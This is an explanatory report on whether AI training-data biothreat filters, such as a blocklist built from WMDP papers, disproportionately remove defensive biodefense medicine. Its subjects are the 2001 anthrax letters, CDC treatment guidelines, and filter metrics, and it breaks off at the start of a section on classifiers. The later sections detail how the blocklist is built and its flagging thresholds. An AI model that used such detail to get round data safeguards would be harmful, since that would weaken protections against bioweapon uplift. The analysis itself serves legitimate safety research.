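# Biodefense and bioterrorism preparedness literature in filtered AI training data

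## The anthrax letters, the medical writing around them and the filters that now read it

Biodefense literature is medical, public health and scientific writing about diseases that someone might spread on purpose. It covers how to recognize and treat them, how to vaccinate against them, and how hospitals and laboratories should prepare for an outbreak. Much of it is about anthrax, smallpox, plague, tularemia and botulism. Governments list the microbes and toxins that cause these diseases as threat agents, meaning possible weapons, and their names appear on nearly every page that doctors have written about defending against them.

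Developers of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, now use biothreat filters to remove training text that might help a user make a biological weapon. Many of these filters look for the names of threat agents, so they may well remove defensive medical writing, which uses the same names. Researchers can measure whether the filters remove more of this writing than of any other kind, and whether a model trained on the remaining text knows less medicine as a result.

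### The attacks of 2001 and what followed

In September and October 2001 someone mailed envelopes containing anthrax spores to news organizations and to two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Investigators recovered four envelopes, two postmarked September 18 and two postmarked October 9. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, allow for a possible fifth. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) counted 22 people who fell ill, half with inhalational anthrax and half with the skin form. Five of those with inhalational anthrax died. Counts of 23 include a laboratory worker who caught a skin infection while processing samples for the investigation.

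Twelve of the 22 patients were mail handlers. About 32,000 people started preventive antibiotics, and health authorities advised a full 60-day course for roughly 10,300 of them. Jernigan and colleagues knew of no further cases at the sites where exposed people had started the drugs. In August 2008 the FBI and the Justice Department announced that they had been about to charge Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. Ivins had died before they could charge him, and no court has tested the case.

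*Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, puts the bioterrorism appropriation that President Bush signed on January 10, 2002, at $2.9 billion. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which the Senate had approved 98 to 0, followed in June. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), it authorized $2.4 billion for fiscal 2002 and $2.0 billion for 2003, including $509 million for smallpox vaccine and $640 million for the national stockpile of emergency medicines. Its provisions for grants to train health workers, a national preparedness plan, and a report to Congress every two years led more or less directly to new documents.

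The same act and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 tightened the rules for laboratories that hold listed agents, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 and the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, both described in *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*, supported medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs, antitoxins and tests meant for use against threat agents.

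Research grew too. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main US funder of work on infections, backed at least 60 major initiatives in fiscal 2002 to 2004, including eight regional research centers and eleven high-security laboratories, according to its own ten-year review, *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. By 2014, US spending on civilian biodefense since the attacks had reached about $79 billion, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* covers about 1,090 papers from 1991 to 2021 and links a marked rise after 2000 to the letters. The US health department helped fund about a third of the papers.

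NIAID's support for biodefense is now less certain. In early 2026, *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, relayed news that NIAID staff expected biodefense to lose priority. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget was then going to emerging infections and related threats. Some of the work may move to the military. The U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets NIH transfer money to the department, which then awards the contracts for countermeasures.

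### Guidance that came before the letters

The best-known documents in this literature were published before the letters were mailed. The Working Group on Civilian Biodefense, a panel of experts from universities, government and the military, wrote consensus statements on all five diseases for *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. *Anthrax as a Biological Weapon*, by Inglesby, Henderson and colleagues, came out on May 12, 1999, and *Smallpox as a Biological Weapon*, by Henderson, Inglesby and colleagues, followed on June 9. *Plague as a Biological Weapon* came out on May 3, 2000, and *Botulinum toxin as a biological weapon* on February 28, 2001. The last of the five, *Tularemia as a Biological Weapon*, by Dennis, Inglesby, Henderson and colleagues, is dated June 6, 2001, more than three months before the first postmark.

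The legal groundwork is also older. Congress ordered a list of dangerous agents in 1996, and the 2002 act built on a 2000 law on public health emergencies.

The letters led to more medical writing on anthrax and forced revisions to earlier guidance. The panel issued a new statement, *Anthrax as a Biological Weapon, 2002*, on May 1, 2002, after searching the medical literature up to that January. Jernigan and colleagues explain that the advice before the attacks reserved preventive antibiotics for people directly exposed to an envelope, which proved too narrow when postal workers fell ill. If a filter removes the newer documents and leaves the older ones, a model could learn advice that doctors have since abandoned.

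### Five diseases in the highest category

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) chose its priority agents at a meeting on June 3 and 4, 1999, well before the letters. *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002) describes the method. Experts considered illness and death, the potential to reach large populations, public fear, and the special preparations health services would need. CDC staff then turned these judgments into ratings and sorted the agents into Categories A, B and C. The five diseases went into Category A, the highest, along with viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. The experts had no information on which agent an attacker was likely to use, so a place in Category A reflects the severity of the consequences, not the probability of an attack.

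Rotz and colleagues gave all five diseases the top mark for special preparedness needs, such as stockpiled drugs, closer surveillance or better diagnostic tests. Nothing else they rated, including the hemorrhagic fevers, received it. Category A was partly a list of preparation work for public health, and that work added to the amount of writing by producing manuals, training courses and vaccine trials full of agent names.

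Each of the five also occurs, or once occurred, without any attacker:

- Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals that people usually catch from livestock, hides or wool. Bales, Dannenberg and colleagues (2002), in *Epidemiologic Responses to Anthrax Outbreaks*, reviewed 49 CDC field investigations from 1950 to August 2001. The bacterium had caused disease in 41 of them, 24 in agricultural settings and 11 in textile mills.
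- Smallpox is a viral disease that spreads from person to person and killed about 30 percent of untreated patients. It circulated for centuries until vaccination ended it in the late 1970s.
- Plague, the bacterial disease behind the Black Death, persists in wild rodents and their fleas. A few people in the western United States still catch it in most years.
- Tularemia is a bacterial infection that people catch from animals, as Evans and Friedlander (1997), in *Tularemia*, explained in a textbook of military medicine. Hunters and people with tick bites are typical patients.
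- Botulism is a paralysis that follows poisoning by a bacterial toxin, often from badly preserved food. The trade publisher HMP Global Learning Network puts natural US outbreaks at about 20 a year.

Other authorities classify the agents differently. The European Medicines Agency's top category adds the agents of brucellosis, Q fever, glanders and melioidosis, according to *Epidemiology of Pathogens Listed as Potential Bioterrorism Agents, the Netherlands, 2009‒2019*. A longer list covers more of ordinary infectious disease medicine. A search for agent names matches a report on sick cattle as readily as a plan for a bioterrorist attack.

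### How and why developers filter

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Many developers end pretraining with annealing, a shorter stage that uses more high-quality and scientific text. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, were trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and another 50 billion in annealing. A journal article can enter the training data at either stage.

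Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or screen requests before the model receives them. Both safeguards leave the knowledge in the model, and users have repeatedly found ways to get answers anyway. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to safeguard because nobody can recall them after release, as the University of Oxford noted in *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. EleutherAI reasons that a model that lacks knowledge of dangerous material is of little use to an attacker even if it never refuses. Some commercial developers also report filtering, but EleutherAI found in 2025 that none had described their methods or how much text they removed.

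The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of terms that a program searches for in each document. If a document contains enough of them, the program removes it or flags it for closer review. This takes little computation, which matters when there are hundreds of millions of documents, but matching terms doesn't show why an author used them. A classifier is a model trained on labeled examples to score how likely a text is to belong to the unwanted category. Developers can use either tool alone, or run the classifier only on documents the blocklist has flagged.

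Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, 20 of them unwanted, and a filter flags 50, including 15 of the unwanted ones. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are unwanted, here 15 of 50, or 30 percent. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter flags, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. The other 35 flagged documents are false positives, meaning harmless documents flagged by mistake. A developer who worries mainly about weapons will accept many false positives to raise recall. These do little damage if they are scattered across the whole collection, but considerably more if they are concentrated in one small field of medicine.

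Both numbers also depend on how the developer defines "unwanted". Removing an article on treating inhalational anthrax is a success if the definition covers all detailed discussion of threat agents, but a false positive if it covers only text that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers often work with proxy knowledge, which is less sensitive material close to the dangerous kind. EleutherAI used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which supplies both test questions and collections of papers. A filter can be very precise at finding proxy knowledge and still remove a lot of text that is useful to doctors.

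### Three meanings of "most heavily hit"

The claim that filters hit biodefense literature hardest could mean at least three things. Removal rate is the fraction of a body of literature that a filter removes. Share of removals is the fraction of everything the filter removes, from all sources, that comes from that literature. Knowledge loss is the drop in accuracy on questions about the literature's content between a model trained on all the text and an otherwise identical model trained on the filtered text.

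The figures below are invented. They describe a filter that removes one million documents in total.

| Invented literature | Documents | Removed | Removal rate | Share of removals | Accuracy before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense medicine | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 0.6% | 70%, then 66% |
| General microbiology | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 20% | 40% | 72%, then 60% |
| News and other web pages | 50,000,000 | 594,000 | 1.2% | 59.4% | 80%, then 80% |

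Biodefense medicine has by far the highest removal rate and by far the smallest share of removals. Its knowledge loss, four points, is a third of the loss in general microbiology. That last result rests on the assumption that textbooks and news stories still carry most of the same facts after filtering. If the 6,000 missing papers were the only source for some diagnostic sign or treatment, the loss could be the largest of the three without any change in the document counts. Knowledge loss is the only one of these measures that a physician asking a model about an odd skin lesion has reason to care about, while a developer tallying discarded data will care about share of removals.

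EleutherAI's blocklist flagged about a tenth of more than 400 million documents, or over 40 million. If a biodefense literature of 100,000 documents were removed entirely, it would make up about a quarter of one percent of that total. Biodefense writing would have to run to millions of documents to make up the largest share of removals.

Removal rate and knowledge loss are harder to determine, and the usual tests of a filter's side effects do not help much. EleutherAI saw little change on most of its general benchmarks and came to think that filtering too little is more common than filtering too much. Those benchmarks cover broad knowledge, common sense and sentence completion, so a model could lose most of its knowledge of tularemia and its scores would barely change.

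## What the clinical and preparedness literature contains and how large it is

If filters remove tularemia papers from training data, how much medical knowledge a model loses depends on what those papers contain and whether the same facts appear in text the filters keep. There are three main kinds of biodefense writing. Clinical guidance gives doctors recommendations on recognizing, treating and preventing a disease. Countermeasure research reports tests of drugs, vaccines and antitoxins, many of them in animals. Preparedness plans cover stockpiles, vaccination clinics and overcrowded hospitals. All three kinds name threat agents, but a vaccine trial and a hospital surge plan otherwise share little vocabulary.

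### From the JAMA statements to current guidance

The Working Group on Civilian Biodefense wrote its five JAMA statements in much the same way. For each one, 21 to 25 experts searched the medical literature on a disease and its possible use as a weapon, exchanged drafts, and agreed on recommendations. CDC has since taken over this work and now has newer guidance on all five diseases. The 21st Century Cures Act requires the US health department to maintain guidelines for using medical countermeasures.

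| Disease | Working group statement | Newest CDC guidance | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 1999, revised 2002 | 2023, corrected 2024 | Many more substitute drugs; new advice on anthrax meningitis |
| Plague | 2000 | 2021 | Ciprofloxacin becomes a first choice; advice for newborns and for forms other than pneumonic plague |
| Botulism | 2001 | 2021 | Covers natural cases as well as attacks; rules for overstretched hospitals |
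| Tularemia | 2001 | 2025 | Same drugs for outbreaks of any size; streptomycin drops to the third tier |
| Smallpox | 1999 | 2015 for vaccination, plus a current web page on treatment | Advice on three stockpiled vaccines; two approved antiviral drugs |

In the 2001 tularemia statement, Dennis and colleagues preferred streptomycin, an injected antibiotic, when hospitals could treat patients individually, and oral doxycycline or ciprofloxacin when there were too many patients for that. *Tularemia Antimicrobial Treatment and Prophylaxis* (Nelson, Meaney-Delman and colleagues, 2025) recommends ciprofloxacin, levofloxacin, gentamicin or doxycycline whatever the size of the outbreak. Streptomycin still works well, but CDC now keeps it in reserve because it carries a higher risk of certain side effects, US supplies are limited, and few hospital staff are used to preparing it. The 2025 paper also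 shortens the preventive course for exposed people, which with ciprofloxacin fell from 14 days to 7.

CDC had already dropped the same division for plague, because it may be unclear at first how large an outbreak will become. *Antimicrobial Treatment and Prophylaxis of Plague* (Nelson, Meaney-Delman and colleagues, 2021) also moved ciprofloxacin from the alternatives to the first-line drugs. The working group's 2000 advice covered pneumonic plague, the lung infection that an airborne attack would cause. The 2021 paper adds bubonic plague, the usual natural form, and infections of the blood, throat and brain lining.

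Anthrax guidance has gone through the most editions. After the working group's 2002 revision, CDC held an expert meeting in 2006, which Stern, Uhde and colleagues (2008) summarized in *Conference Report on Public Health and Clinical Guidelines for Anthrax*. Later panels led to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Expert Panel Meetings* (Hendricks, Wright and colleagues, 2014). The current edition is *CDC Guidelines for the Prevention and Treatment of Anthrax, 2023* (Bower, Yu and colleagues, 2023). It lists many substitute drugs for patients who can't tolerate the usual ones, or for an attack that exhausts supplies or involves a resistant strain. It also includes new advice on anthrax meningitis, which kills about 92 percent of patients even with treatment.

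Less than nine months later, CDC published an *Erratum* (2024) that corrected doses or dosing intervals for six antibiotics in the 2023 guideline. A model trained on the guideline without the correction would learn the wrong figures. The correction contains the word "anthrax" only once, in the guideline's title, while the guideline's opening summary alone contains it nine times. A filter that counts such names could easily discard the guideline and keep the correction.

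Rao, Sobel and colleagues (2021) write in *Clinical Guidelines for Diagnosis and Treatment of Botulism, 2021* that no comprehensive clinical guideline for botulism existed before theirs. The working group's 2001 statement, *Botulinum toxin as a biological weapon*, was about an attack. The 2021 guideline also covers contaminated food, infected wounds and injections of overly concentrated toxin, though not botulism in infants. The most urgent advice in both is to give antitoxin without delay, and the working group told doctors not to wait for laboratory tests.

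Smallpox guidance changed along with the vaccines. CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) issued recommendations in June 2001, and its *Draft Recommendations for Use of Smallpox Vaccine* recounts how CDC asked it to review them after the attacks that fall. The committee's advice still dealt mainly with vaccinating people before any case appeared. *Clinical Guidance for Smallpox Vaccine Use in a Postevent Vaccination Program*, by Petersen, Damon and colleagues (2015), covers what doctors should do after a release. Two of the three stockpiled vaccines contain a live virus that can multiply in the body. The third, Imvamune, contains one that cannot, and the guidance prefers it for people with eczema or certain immune problems who have no known exposure.

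In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed Imvamune under the name JYNNEOS. CDC's advisers now recommend it for uses outside bioterrorism planning. *Use of JYNNEOS (Smallpox and Monkeypox Vaccine, Live, Nonreplicating) for Preexposure Vaccination* (Rao, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) covers laboratory and health workers, and *Use of JYNNEOS (Smallpox and Mpox Vaccine, Live, Nonreplicating)* (2025) covers adults at risk during mpox outbreaks. According to CDC's *Caring for Patients with Monkeypox*, tecovirimat, which FDA approved for smallpox, is usually the first drug doctors consider when mpox patients need more than supportive care. An article on smallpox countermeasures can therefore be useful to doctors who prevent or treat mpox.

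A new edition seldom replaces an old one completely. The 2001 tularemia statement covered diagnosis, but the 2025 guideline leaves out diagnostic testing. The 2023 anthrax guideline doesn't repeat the 2014 advice on intensive care, and for vaccination it refers readers to *Use of Anthrax Vaccine in the United States* (Bower, Schiffer and colleagues, 2019). CDC's current anthrax recommendations are therefore spread across three documents and an erratum.

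Outdated advice also exists in more copies than newer advice. The 2001 tularemia statement has 1,223 citations in Scopus, and local health departments wrote their own versions of it. Its division between small and mass-casualty outbreaks still appears in a December 2024 review, *Development of Effective Medical Countermeasures Against the Main Biowarfare Agents*. A filter that removed tularemia documents at random would be much more likely to eliminate the 2025 advice than the 2001 advice.

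### Inside the tularemia guideline

The 2025 tularemia guideline starts with naturally occurring disease. Doctors report about 200 to 300 US cases a year, from every state except Hawaii. Ticks, deer flies, sick animals and contaminated water can all spread the infection. Large outbreaks have followed wars. In Kosovo, an increase in rodents after the fighting led to more than 900 suspected cases in 1999 and 2000.

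Symptoms depend on how the bacteria enter the body. A bite or cut usually leads to swollen glands, often with a skin ulcer, while contaminated food or water can cause a throat infection. Breathing in the bacteria causes pneumonia, typically the most severe form of the disease. The type found only in North America kills about 2 to 3 percent of patients, and the other type kills fewer than 1 percent. A short passage then covers the bacterium's military history and why governments plan for an attack.

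The evidence behind the recommendations is limited because few people catch the disease. Nelson and colleagues drew on a review of 870 published cases from 1993 to 2023, of which only 11 percent came from reports with a low risk of bias. They also used US surveillance records on 1,153 patients and a separate review that found 52 cases in pregnant women since 1930. In a 1998 outbreak in Sweden, one of the more informative, doctors successfully treated 41 of 43 patients with oral ciprofloxacin.

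Six tables hold most of the practical content. They list drugs, doses and durations for adults, children, pregnant women and newborns, with separate tables for treating the sick and for protecting people after exposure. The text adds advice for older patients, people with weak immune systems and breastfeeding mothers. It advises doctors who suspect an attack to treat patients with two different classes of antibiotic until tests show which drugs work. If supplies run out, doctors can use the alternative drugs and then the third-tier ones.

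Much of this is hard to find in ordinary medical text. Of the four first-line drugs for adults, only doxycycline has FDA approval for treating tularemia, and no drug has approval for preventing it. Doctors can legally prescribe the others, but a model trained only on the approved uses listed on US drug labels would not learn that CDC recommends ciprofloxacin and gentamicin for tularemia. General textbooks probably fill some of the gap, but they are unlikely to list every dose for premature babies.

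Doctors who treat tularemia in hunters and farmers have also depended on advice written with terrorism in mind. *Tularemia treatment*, a review published in January 2024, found that current international recommendations were mainly meant for bioterrorism emergencies, and called for advice better suited to the varied and sometimes chronic cases that doctors see. For tularemia, at least, removing the bioterrorism literature would also remove much of the guidance for treating natural infections.

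### How often the names appear

A hand count of the opening summaries of the five CDC documents shows how densely the names occur. The counts include names inside phrases such as "anthrax vaccine" but exclude bibliographic references. The last column counts mentions of bioterrorism, bioweapons, deliberate release or contamination, and mass exposure or casualties.

| Guidance | Words (approx.) | Names of the disease or its agent | Names per 100 words | Mentions of an attack |
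|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax, 2023 | 305 | 14 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Plague, 2021 | 285 | 9 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Botulism, 2021 | 215 | 12 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Tularemia, 2025 | 385 | 9 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Smallpox vaccination, 2015 | 415 | 22 | 5.3 | 1 |

Together the five summaries contain 66 names from lists of threat agents in about 1,600 words, or one every 24 words. Mentions of an attack are about a quarter as common. Most of the repetition of agent names has nothing to do with terrorism, since a measles guideline would repeat the word "measles" just as often.

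The two summaries with the most names per 100 words have the fewest mentions of an attack. The smallpox summary doesn't contain the word "bioterrorism". It mentions an attack once, as an "intentional or accidental release", and otherwise CDC uses the milder term "postevent". Whether a filter reacts more strongly to the smallpox document or the plague document would depend on whether its designers chose names or attack terms.

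### Research on drugs, vaccines and antitoxins

Under its Animal Rule, FDA can approve a drug based on well-controlled animal studies when human trials of its effectiveness would be unethical and field trials aren't feasible. Researchers can't ethically infect people with plague to test a drug, for example, and there are no smallpox patients to enroll in a trial. A drug's safety in people still has to be established separately.

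FDA used the rule to approve tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018 and brincidofovir in 2021. According to CDC's *Clinical Treatment of Smallpox*, researchers measured tecovirimat's effect on survival in animals infected with the smallpox virus or a close relative, and tested its safety in 359 healthy volunteers. FDA's advisers voted 17 to 0 that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. Nobody has shown that any drug works in people sick with smallpox, so the evidence for how well these drugs work comes mostly from laboratory and animal studies.

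The plague guideline uses such studies to recommend treatments. In one experiment, four of nine African green monkeys with pneumonic plague survived on doxycycline. In two follow-up studies none of ten did, although the drug may have built up to toxic levels. Among macaques, seven of eight survived when treatment began 6 hours after fever began, and six of eight when it began after 15 hours. In a human trial in Tanzania, 29 of 30 patients with bubonic plague survived on doxycycline. Nelson and colleagues therefore list the drug as a first choice for bubonic plague but only as an alternative for pneumonic plague.

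A physician needs the guideline's recommendation far more than the monkey data. If a filter removed the animal studies but left the guideline, a model could still give the right recommendation, though it might not be able to explain it. If the filter also removed the guideline, the model would have to learn the recommendation from a textbook or review. Animal studies matter more directly to researchers designing new drugs and to doctors when two guidelines disagree.

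Antitoxin research is much older than the biodefense programs. Bower and colleagues cite a death rate of about 8 percent among patients with skin anthrax who received antiserum, an early kind of antitoxin, between 1903 and 1941. The rate was 24 percent among patients who went without it between 1888 and 1920. Medical care improved in other ways over these years, so the comparison is rough.

Vaccine papers read mostly like immunology. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* classifies 45 percent of its articles as immunology. The five most common author keywords were "anthrax", "Bacillus anthracis", "vaccine", "protective antigen" and "anthrax vaccine". Protective antigen is the bacterial protein that current vaccines mainly target. None of the five keywords refers to weapons or terrorism, but a search for agent names would match three of them.

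### Stockpiles, clinics and crowded hospitals

Preparedness plans are mostly about logistics. Health departments need plans for handing out drugs and vaccines from the Strategic National Stockpile. CDC's *Updated Post-Event Smallpox Response Plan* announced the third version of the national smallpox plan and a guide for vaccination clinics. Laboratories also need instructions. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) describes how a suspected smallpox sample would go first to a laboratory in CDC's response network and then, if positive, to CDC for confirmation.

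Botulism puts unusual pressure on hospitals because patients may need ventilators for weeks. Rao and colleagues describe three levels of hospital response. At the conventional level, staff provide normal care and might fit extra beds into patient rooms. At the contingency level, they improvise without lowering the quality of care, for example by moving patients into surgical recovery areas. At the crisis level, demand exceeds supply, care suffers, and staff might have to treat people in classrooms. Five patients struggling to breathe might be manageable in one emergency department and a crisis in another, so each hospital has to decide in advance what will trigger a move to the next level.

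This material is about beds, staff, ventilators and waiting times, and apart from the name of the disease, much of it could come from a hurricane plan. Losing it would do little to a model's knowledge of medicine, although the model might be less useful to hospital administrators.

Many local documents mix planning with clinical advice. Sacramento County's *Medical Treatment and Response to Suspected Tularemia* has twelve parts, including symptoms, laboratory diagnosis, treatment, infectious waste, autopsies and how to report a case outside business hours. *Recognition and Management of Bioterrorism Infections*, written for family physicians in 2003, covers the signs of disease and the need to calm worried patients. A filter that removed either one as a planning document would also remove some medical advice.

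### How large the literature is

The anthrax vaccine study shows most clearly how one part of the field has grown. Its search of Web of Science, a database of journal articles, returned 1,750 results. Removing reviews, editorials and other unsuitable items left 34 articles from 1904 to 1990 and 1,090 from 1991 to 2021, an increase from one article every two or three years to about 35 a year.

Some of the increase may be an artifact, because Web of Science includes abstracts for most articles only from 1991 on, so a search of earlier years depends largely on titles. The pattern after 1991 is more reliable. Output peaked from 2006 to 2008, with 77, 73 and 71 articles, which together make up a fifth of the total. The peak came five to seven years after the 2001 anthrax letters, about as long as new grants might take to produce published experiments. Output has declined since 2013.

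Scientists in the United States contributed to 61 percent of the articles, those in the United Kingdom to 9 percent and those in India to 6 percent. The US Army's infectious disease institute produced 87 articles, more than any other institution, and CDC produced 66. According to the study's abstract, the US health department, NIH and NIAID funded about 90 percent of the articles. That figure seems to come from adding their separate shares of 33, 31 and 26 percent. NIAID is part of NIH, and NIH is part of the health department, so the sum counts many articles two or three times.

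The wider literature has less clear boundaries than the literature on anthrax vaccines. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free search engine, lets users search by subject headings that the library assigns to articles. The 2001 botulinum statement has fourteen headings. Three, "Bioterrorism", "Biological Warfare" and "Civil Defense", are about attacks and emergencies, and the rest include "Botulism", "Infection Control" and "Public Health".

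A PubMed search for the bioterrorism heading would find this statement but could miss a case report on a family poisoned by home-canned beans. A search for botulinum toxin would return a lot of research on its use as a drug for wrinkles and muscle spasms. PubMed counts therefore depend heavily on the search term. They also leave out most county guides, hospital plans and training slides, which never appeared in a journal.

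Even if each of the five diseases had ten topics with 1,750 records each, as many as anthrax vaccines has, the total would be 87,500 documents. That is less than 0.3% of the more than 40 million documents that EleutherAI's blocklist flagged.

### How much of it reaches training data

A filter can remove only what a developer has collected, and the most useful clinical documents are easy to collect. CDC's guidelines on anthrax, plague, botulism and tularemia are free in full on PubMed Central, NIH's archive of journal articles, and CDC's smallpox guidance is on its own website. Whether these documents end up in training data therefore probably depends more on filtering than on access.

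Public access to research papers is more mixed. About 31 percent of the anthrax vaccine articles had NIH funding. NIH has required its grantees to deposit accepted papers in PubMed Central since April 2008, but by then two of the three busiest years for anthrax vaccine research had ended. The archive also allows bulk downloading of only part of its collection, so a paper that anyone can read online may still be missing from a training set.

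Preparedness documents are usually free, but they tend to disappear when agencies reorganize their websites. A web archive at the University of North Texas still has CDC's notice about the third smallpox plan and a five-page CDC summary of the 2001 tularemia statement, including its old drug table.

The American Medical Association holds the copyright to the JAMA statements, but full copies circulate. For example, *Botulinum toxin as a biological weapon* is in a public file collection run by the Apache Tika software project. The abstracts are much easier to find, so a model's training data may include a statement's abstract but not the rest of it.

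Filtering out an abstract removes more medical knowledge for some statements than for others. In the 1999 anthrax abstract, Inglesby and colleagues list the subjects of their recommendations, such as diagnosis, vaccination and treatment, but give none of the advice, so a model would lose almost no medical knowledge if a filter removed it. The botulinum abstract describes double vision, slurred speech and a paralysis that moves down the body, typically 12 to 72 hours after exposure, and includes the advice to give antitoxin before test results come back.

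## How biothreat filters are designed to choose text

Whether a filter would remove that botulinum abstract depends largely on which documents its designers used as examples of unwanted text. EleutherAI built its filter from WMDP's collections of papers, and Anthropic used WMDP's questions to test several filter designs of its own. Both groups' filters are therefore likely to draw the line between weapons research and medicine where WMDP's creators drew it.

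### What WMDP counts as unwanted

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so the team wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team withheld 122 biology questions it judged too sensitive.

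The public set has 1,273 biology questions:

| Category | What it covers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Published research on altered pathogens | 233 |
| Dual-use virology | Virus research with both helpful and harmful uses | 228 |
| Viral vector research | Modified viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy | 228 |
| Expanding access | Barriers that limit who can obtain an agent | 135 |
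| Bioweapons and bioterrorism, plus reverse genetics and easy editing | Past weapons programs and attacks; laboratory techniques for reconstructing viruses | 449 together |

Most of these subjects concern viruses. Li and colleagues say they focused on agents that could spread from person to person and cause a pandemic, such as influenza and smallpox, and added some material on deadly agents that don't spread this way, such as anthrax. Of the five main biodefense diseases, only smallpox clearly belongs to the first group.

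Li and colleagues also chose mainly offensive knowledge. They reasoned that removing defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety rules, could hinder legitimate users. A filter that strictly followed this principle would keep most text on biodefense medicine.

The principle is harder to apply to the category on bioweapons and bioterrorism. Li and colleagues argue that a model could lose its knowledge of historical weapons programs without losing much about countermeasures or general biology. That is plausible if the facts can be removed separately, but filters usually remove whole documents, and medical authors often cover the history and the medicine in the same document. A filter that removed the 2025 tularemia guideline because of its short passage on military history would also remove its treatment tables.

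Along with the questions, Li and colleagues assembled two collections of papers from PubMed. The "forget" collection has 24,453 papers, about 19 for every biology question, including the papers used to write the questions. The "retain" collection has 66,360 papers on general biology. They did not publish which papers they used for which questions, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a paper is in the forget collection for its laboratory methods or for a passage of history.

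The retain collection may matter even more for doctors. To build it, Li and colleagues sampled papers from across biology, left out everything in the forget collection, and used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of the biosecurity questions. The keywords probably excluded many harmless medical papers too. A classifier trained on the two collections would get many unwanted papers about threat agents and few harmless ones, so it could do well in training by flagging any paper about those agents.

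There is some evidence that WMDP is a good stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested two models before and after unlearning, a technique for suppressing knowledge in a trained model. Both before and after, the models scored about as well on the 122 withheld questions as on the public ones. The team had no matching set of questions on defensive medicine, and its closest tests of harmless knowledge were general exam questions in subjects such as virology and college biology.

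### From 15,231 papers to 6,178 terms

EleutherAI used 15,231 of the forget papers to build its blocklist and kept others for tuning and testing. The work had three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted scientific terms from each paper. EleutherAI's instructions asked for names of organisms, diseases, compounds and methods that rarely appear in ordinary text.
2. The same model judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. EleutherAI left the detailed criteria out of its paper as a precaution.
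3. EleutherAI compared how often each term appeared in forget papers and in general biology papers. It kept a term if forget papers made up at least 40 percent of its occurrences.

The 40 percent rule is fairly loose. A term found in 40 forget papers and 60 general biology papers would stay on the list. Forget papers make up 27 percent of the papers in collections the size of WMDP's, so a term with no connection to biosecurity would score about 27 percent. To reach 40 percent, a term only has to be about 1.8 times as common in forget papers as in the others. EleutherAI chose the figure by testing a range of values on papers it had set aside.

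Disease names could easily pass this test. If Li and colleagues used "tularemia" as a keyword, almost no papers in the retain collection would contain the word, and nearly all its occurrences would be in forget papers. They did not publish their keywords, so whether they used any particular name is a guess. The same pattern would hold for every name they did use, even if most papers containing it were harmless.

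The final blocklist has 6,178 terms, and EleutherAI printed a random sample of 100. Most come from virology, immunology and laboratory work. The sample includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies", "bioinformatics" and Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme laboratories routinely use to copy DNA. EleutherAI had told Llama to skip "coronavirus" because the pandemic had made it an everyday word, but the plural "coronaviruses" is in the sample.

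None of the 100 sampled terms is a name for anthrax, smallpox, plague, tularemia or botulism, or for the microbes and toxin that cause them. This is weak evidence about the full list, because the sample covers only 1.6 percent of its terms. If the list had five relevant names, one for each disease, a random sample of 100 would miss all five about 92 percent of the time. If it had 50, counting scientific names, abbreviations and spelling variants, the sample would miss them all about 44 percent of the time. The list would need roughly 180 such names for that chance to fall to 5 percent.

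The sample is better evidence about the list's general makeup, since a subject that supplied a fifth of the terms would almost certainly have shown up in it. The sample's emphasis on viruses and laboratory methods fits WMDP's, and suggests that a paper on how a vaccine works could match more terms than a short guide to treating plague.

A document needs only two terms from the list to trigger the filter. This rule flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents (about 8.3 million). A clinical guideline could easily contain two such terms without naming a threat agent, since many discuss vaccines and patients on immunosuppressive drugs. In the version of the study published at a 2026 machine learning conference, EleutherAI illustrates the process with a line of advice about covering your cough. The blocklist flags the line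 for the word "pathogens", and the classifier then keeps it.

### The classifier as a second opinion

Not every flagged document gets that second check. EleutherAI trained models on several versions of the filtered data, and the classifier has a different role in each:

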